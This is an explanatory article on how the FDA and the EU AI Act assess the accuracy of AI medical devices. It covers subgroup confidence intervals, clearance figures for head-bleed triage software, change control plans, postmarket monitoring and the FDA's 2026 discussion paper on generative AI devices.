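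A device can perform well overall but poorly in a subgroup, so the FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, among other factors. It does not ask makers to include enough patients to prove adequate performance in every subgroup, only in those they make a specific claim about.

The draft includes a fictitious example of a program that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". In a study of 25,000 patients, it finds 84 percent of those with the disease, with an interval of 82.9 to 85 percent. Only 75 of the patients (0.3 percent) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the whole study, the estimate for this group is based on 15 people. The FDA gives it as 83.6 percent and leaves a placeholder for the interval, which would run from roughly 59 to 95 percent. A reader who saw only the 83.6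 percent might conclude that the program worked equally well for everyone.

Even a large subgroup can fall short of the goal. In the FDA's example, the lower limit of the confidence interval for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, must be at least 50 percent. The overall value is 55.3 percent, and the program passes. At one hospital, with about 5,300 patients, the value is 51.4 percent, and its lower limit would be about 49 percent. This doesn't change the outcome because the goal applies to the whole study.

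The FDA also recommends measuring repeatability and reproducibility where feasible. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions such as the operator or device change. A locked image model gives the same output every time it runs on the same file, so the maker would have to scan the patient again. The FDA accepts that this may be impractical or harmful, for instance because of the radiation.

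The FDA warns that when a study includes several observations from one patient, ignoring the correlation between them can make the confidence interval too narrow. The same problem arose when researchers counted 900 answers to 30 dental questions as independent. The FDA accepts methods designed for clustered data, including the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The bootstrap would have to resample whole patients to account for repeated observations.

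A quality check inside the device can also inflate its test results. Suppose a skin program receives 1,000 photographs of diseased skin, rejects 100 as too poor to read, and finds the disease in 855 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 95 percent on the photographs it accepted, but the rejected ones may be the hard cases. The FDA recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected photograph as an error, which in this example lowers the sensitivity to 85.5 percent.

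Finally, the test has to match how people will use the device. If a program works largely on its own, the FDA may put more emphasis on the accuracy of the model alone. If a radiologist makes the final decision, a reader study may be more useful. In such a study, radiologists interpret scans with and without the program, and the maker compares their performance.

### A clearance for a bleeding detector

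Real clearances follow much the same pattern. Most programs that flag bleeding on head scans reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared one of them, NeuroICH, on November 7, 2024. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes data from FDA clearance files, reports that the maker tested it in a blinded study on 376 existing head CT scans.

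The goal was a lower confidence limit of at least 80 percent for sensitivity. Innolitics reports that NeuroICH achieved a sensitivity of 94.81 percent, with a confidence interval of 89.68 to 97.43 percent. It also reports that the program correctly did not flag 92.53 percent of scans without bleeding, a measure called specificity. These percentages correspond to 128 of 135 scans with bleeding and 223 of 241 without.

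NeuroICH therefore missed seven bleeds and raised 18 false alarms. It could have missed up to 17 of the 135 bleeds and still met the sensitivity goal. At the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity, it would miss about one bleed in ten. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a dose calculator, but this program only moves suspicious scans up the queue, and a radiologist still reads the rest.

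The benefit is speed. In a study of a similar program on 314 scans, Innolitics reports an average of 0.65 minutes to send a notification, compared with 72.58 minutes for someone to open the scan under the usual practice. A patient whose bleed the program misses does not get this benefit.

Other clearances in this group report similar figures. The data for Brainomix 360 come from Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke*, and those for the Siemens program from Innolitics' *syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage*:

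| Program | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Miss rate at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroICH | 94.8% | 89.7–97.4% | About 1 in 10 |
| Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke | 96.4% | 92.7–98.7% | About 1 in 14 |
| syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage | 92.8% | 89.3–95.2% | About 1 in 9 |

News reports often leave out the confidence interval. Hall (2025), for example, gives a sensitivity of 86.7 percent for another program, Scaida BrainCT-ICH, without one. If that figure came from 30 bleeds, the interval would run from about 70 to 95 percent, and the program would miss a goal that required the lower end to be at least 80 percent. If it came from 300 bleeds, the interval would run from about 82 to 90 percent, and the program would meet the goal.

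The mix of scans in these studies does not follow an operational profile. Bleeding was present in 36 percent of the NeuroICH scans, far more than many hospitals would see. Sensitivity is measured only on patients with bleeding and specificity only on those without, so the mix doesn't distort either one as long as the cases within each group are typical. But it does affect how often an alarm is correct. In the study, 88 percent of flagged scans showed bleeding, but the figure would be about 59 percent in a hospital where 10 percent of all scans show bleeding.

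The life cycle evidence takes up much less space in these public records. The Siemens entry cites IEC 62304, ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62366-1 for usability. A reader can see how many bleeds the program is likely to miss, but not what the software tests found. The FDA receives more detail than the public does, but it states in its 2025 draft that it generally does not assess compliance with the quality system regulation when it reviews a 510(k).

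### A clinical question or a software failure rate

The FDA treats the accuracy of such a program much as it treats that of a blood test. A blood test can work as designed and still miss a disease, because patients differ and the substance it measures is an imperfect sign of illness. Testing patients whose condition doctors have established by other means shows how often this happens. The 2025 draft therefore refers makers to the FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests.

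If the bleeding detector misses a faint bleed, a reviewer may find no error in the code. The program may not have broken any requirement either, because the maker promised only a detection rate.

Mathematically, though, the two questions are the same. If the inputs are scans with bleeding and a wrong output is a missed bleed, the probability of failure on demand is 1 minus the sensitivity. The locked detector's failures are systematic, yet its maker estimates how often they happen with a traditional statistical method. The FDA said in 2005 that this was impossible for software failures.

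So calling accuracy a clinical question lets the FDA accept the estimate without addressing whether the 2005 argument was wrong. By 2023, the agency had dropped the claim of impossibility anyway.

The clinical study also tests ordinary code, whatever the FDA calls the study. If a programmer's mistake made the detector read scans as darker than they are, the resulting misses would lower the measured sensitivity. The results would not show whether the mistake or a weakness in the trained model caused the misses, but the effect on the patient would be the same.

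But such a study would miss many software faults. The detector might attach a result to the wrong patient when two scans arrive in the same second, or stop sending alerts after a month without a restart. A study that feeds in 376 stored scans one at a time would find neither fault. The FDA still relies on the life cycle process for these faults, and the study does not reduce the need for it.

The modest goals also explain why the FDA can ask for these estimates. Testing against an 80 percent target takes dozens or hundreds of scans, far fewer than the 300,000 trials needed for a very reliable dose calculator. The FDA has not had to decide how to handle an AI device that must fail no more than once in 100,000 uses to be safe.

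### Performance after the sale

A device that performs well before sale may perform worse later, as hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients changes, and doctors use the device in new ways. In a 2025 request for comments, the FDA said that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the agency added that these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

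The 2025 draft recommends a monitoring plan that tracks the model's performance and possible causes of change, such as different patients or corrupted input data. Whether monitoring is mandatory depends on how the device reached the market. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k). For a new type of device, it may make monitoring a special control, which later devices of that type must also meet. For devices that need premarket approval, it may make monitoring a condition of approval.

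In the Disease X example, the program calculates its own performance every six months and sends an email if the result is out of range. That works only if somebody has established the correct diagnoses, and if there are enough of them. A small hospital might see 20 head bleeds in six months. The detector would miss one on average if its sensitivity were 95 percent, and two if it were 90 percent. The hospital could not tell from so few cases which sensitivity the detector had, so the maker would have to combine data from many sites.

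Recalls suggest that problems with AI devices often appear soon after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

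Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. This is a reason to want patient studies, but it doesn't prove that the missing studies caused the recalls, since the devices may have differed in other ways. A recall of an AI device may also be unrelated to its model. Like the older recall figures for software, these counts cannot give a failure rate.

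### Agreeing on the retest before changing the model

A maker that finds a problem will often want to retrain the model, and a significant change can require a new submission to the FDA. The maker can describe changes it foresees in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without another submission.

The FDA first finalised its advice on these plans for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan's three parts, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

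The maker of the bleeding detector might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The protocol would specify where the new scans will come from, who will label them, and which results the new version must achieve. It might require the lower confidence limit for sensitivity to be at least 90 percent on the new scanner, with no significant loss on the old ones. If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

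Nobody can trace what retraining a model will affect. The plan partly makes up for this because the maker and the FDA agree in advance on a sample and a pass mark.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. A version that falls just short of the goal has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test. If the maker trains 20 such versions and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one will pass is about 40 percent. Reusing the same sample creates a different problem, because developers gradually learn what does well on it. A sound plan therefore has to limit the attempts or adjust the pass mark, and specify when the maker will collect new test data.

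For fiscal 2026, the FDA listed a final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general, not just those with AI, among its top priorities. A pump maker could in principle use such a plan to specify in advance how it will retest the dose calculator after an update.

### Generative AI and the competency approach

The methods in the 2025 draft suit a program that answers one question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding, but are harder to apply to a program that writes free text. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The FDA says the paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not consider whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

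The FDA has sought advice on devices that use generative AI since at least 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed them at its first meeting, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA wants to better understand the challenges of these devices and inform future guidance.

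The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes, one of which is how independently the device acts. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), this axis runs from information that does not direct any action, to information that does, to supervised action, to fully autonomous action. For an infusion, a program might summarise the patient's record, recommend a rate, set a rate for a nurse to approve, or change the rate by itself.

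The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that could recommend a tenfold overdose does not need the same evidence as one that could word a reminder badly, even if the two are equally independent.

The two axes correspond roughly to two of the factors in the risk formula p × m × h. Independence affects m, the chance that nobody catches an error, and consequence affects h, the chance that the error then injures the patient. Neither axis measures p, the probability that the device is wrong. A maker can use the axes to work out how low p needs to be, but still has to estimate p.

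The value of m also depends on who reads the output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that programs for patients may need stronger controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake.

The FDA proposes a "competency assessment", modelled on the training of physicians, to provide evidence before a device is sold. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the maker would first test the program on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm its performance in clinical use.

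The agency's reason resembles its old doubts about software. DHInsights, a health technology publication, quotes the FDA as saying that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI. According to a summary by Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, the FDA had already suggested in an earlier paper that quantitative evaluation may be insufficient for generative AI and that new qualitative methods could help.

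A success-run test records only whether each answer was safe, so an unlimited range of outputs does not by itself prevent estimating a failure rate. The difficulties are in sampling realistic questions and grading free text, and a competency assessment would have them too.

Examiners can test physicians on just a small part of medicine because they know a good deal about how people learn. A doctor who handles difficult heart cases well will almost certainly handle easy ones. Nobody has established that the same is true of a language model, which may answer a hard question correctly and then fail when a patient words an easy one differently. A benchmark can be used to estimate p only if its questions match the operational profile. The clinical stage could supply the evidence for such an estimate if it is large enough to reveal failures that matter.

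Variable output also makes monitoring harder, and so does reliance on another company's model. Katten notes that a device maker may have to monitor both its own version and the foundation model, the large general model on which it built its product. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA asks for advice on, among other topics, a master file for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers may rely on without seeing it. This could fill some of the gaps in a device maker's records, but only if the supplier kept good records.

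The paper drew more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the advice as widely varied. Patients, health care providers and device companies all responded, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, broadly supports the FDA's approach to risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it calls the two axes a meaningful advance but wants the FDA to refine them and use them to decide how much evidence each product needs. It also asks the agency not to treat software as a device when it falls outside the legal definition, and warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products or discourage investment. The comments do little to settle how to measure a failure rate, which the FDA may have to address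 in the draft guidance on generative AI that it has made a priority for fiscal 2027.

### Accuracy under the EU's AI Act

The EU sets accuracy requirements in law as well as in guidance. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) generally classes an AI device as high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. Article 15 requires makers to design high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, makers must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used.

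The article sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or confidence level. A maker could therefore report a sensitivity of 95 percent without the confidence interval that the FDA asks for, unless a technical standard or the assessor required one. The EU is more explicit than the FDA about designing for robustness. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safes as ways to do this.

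Under the act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2, 2028 at the latest.
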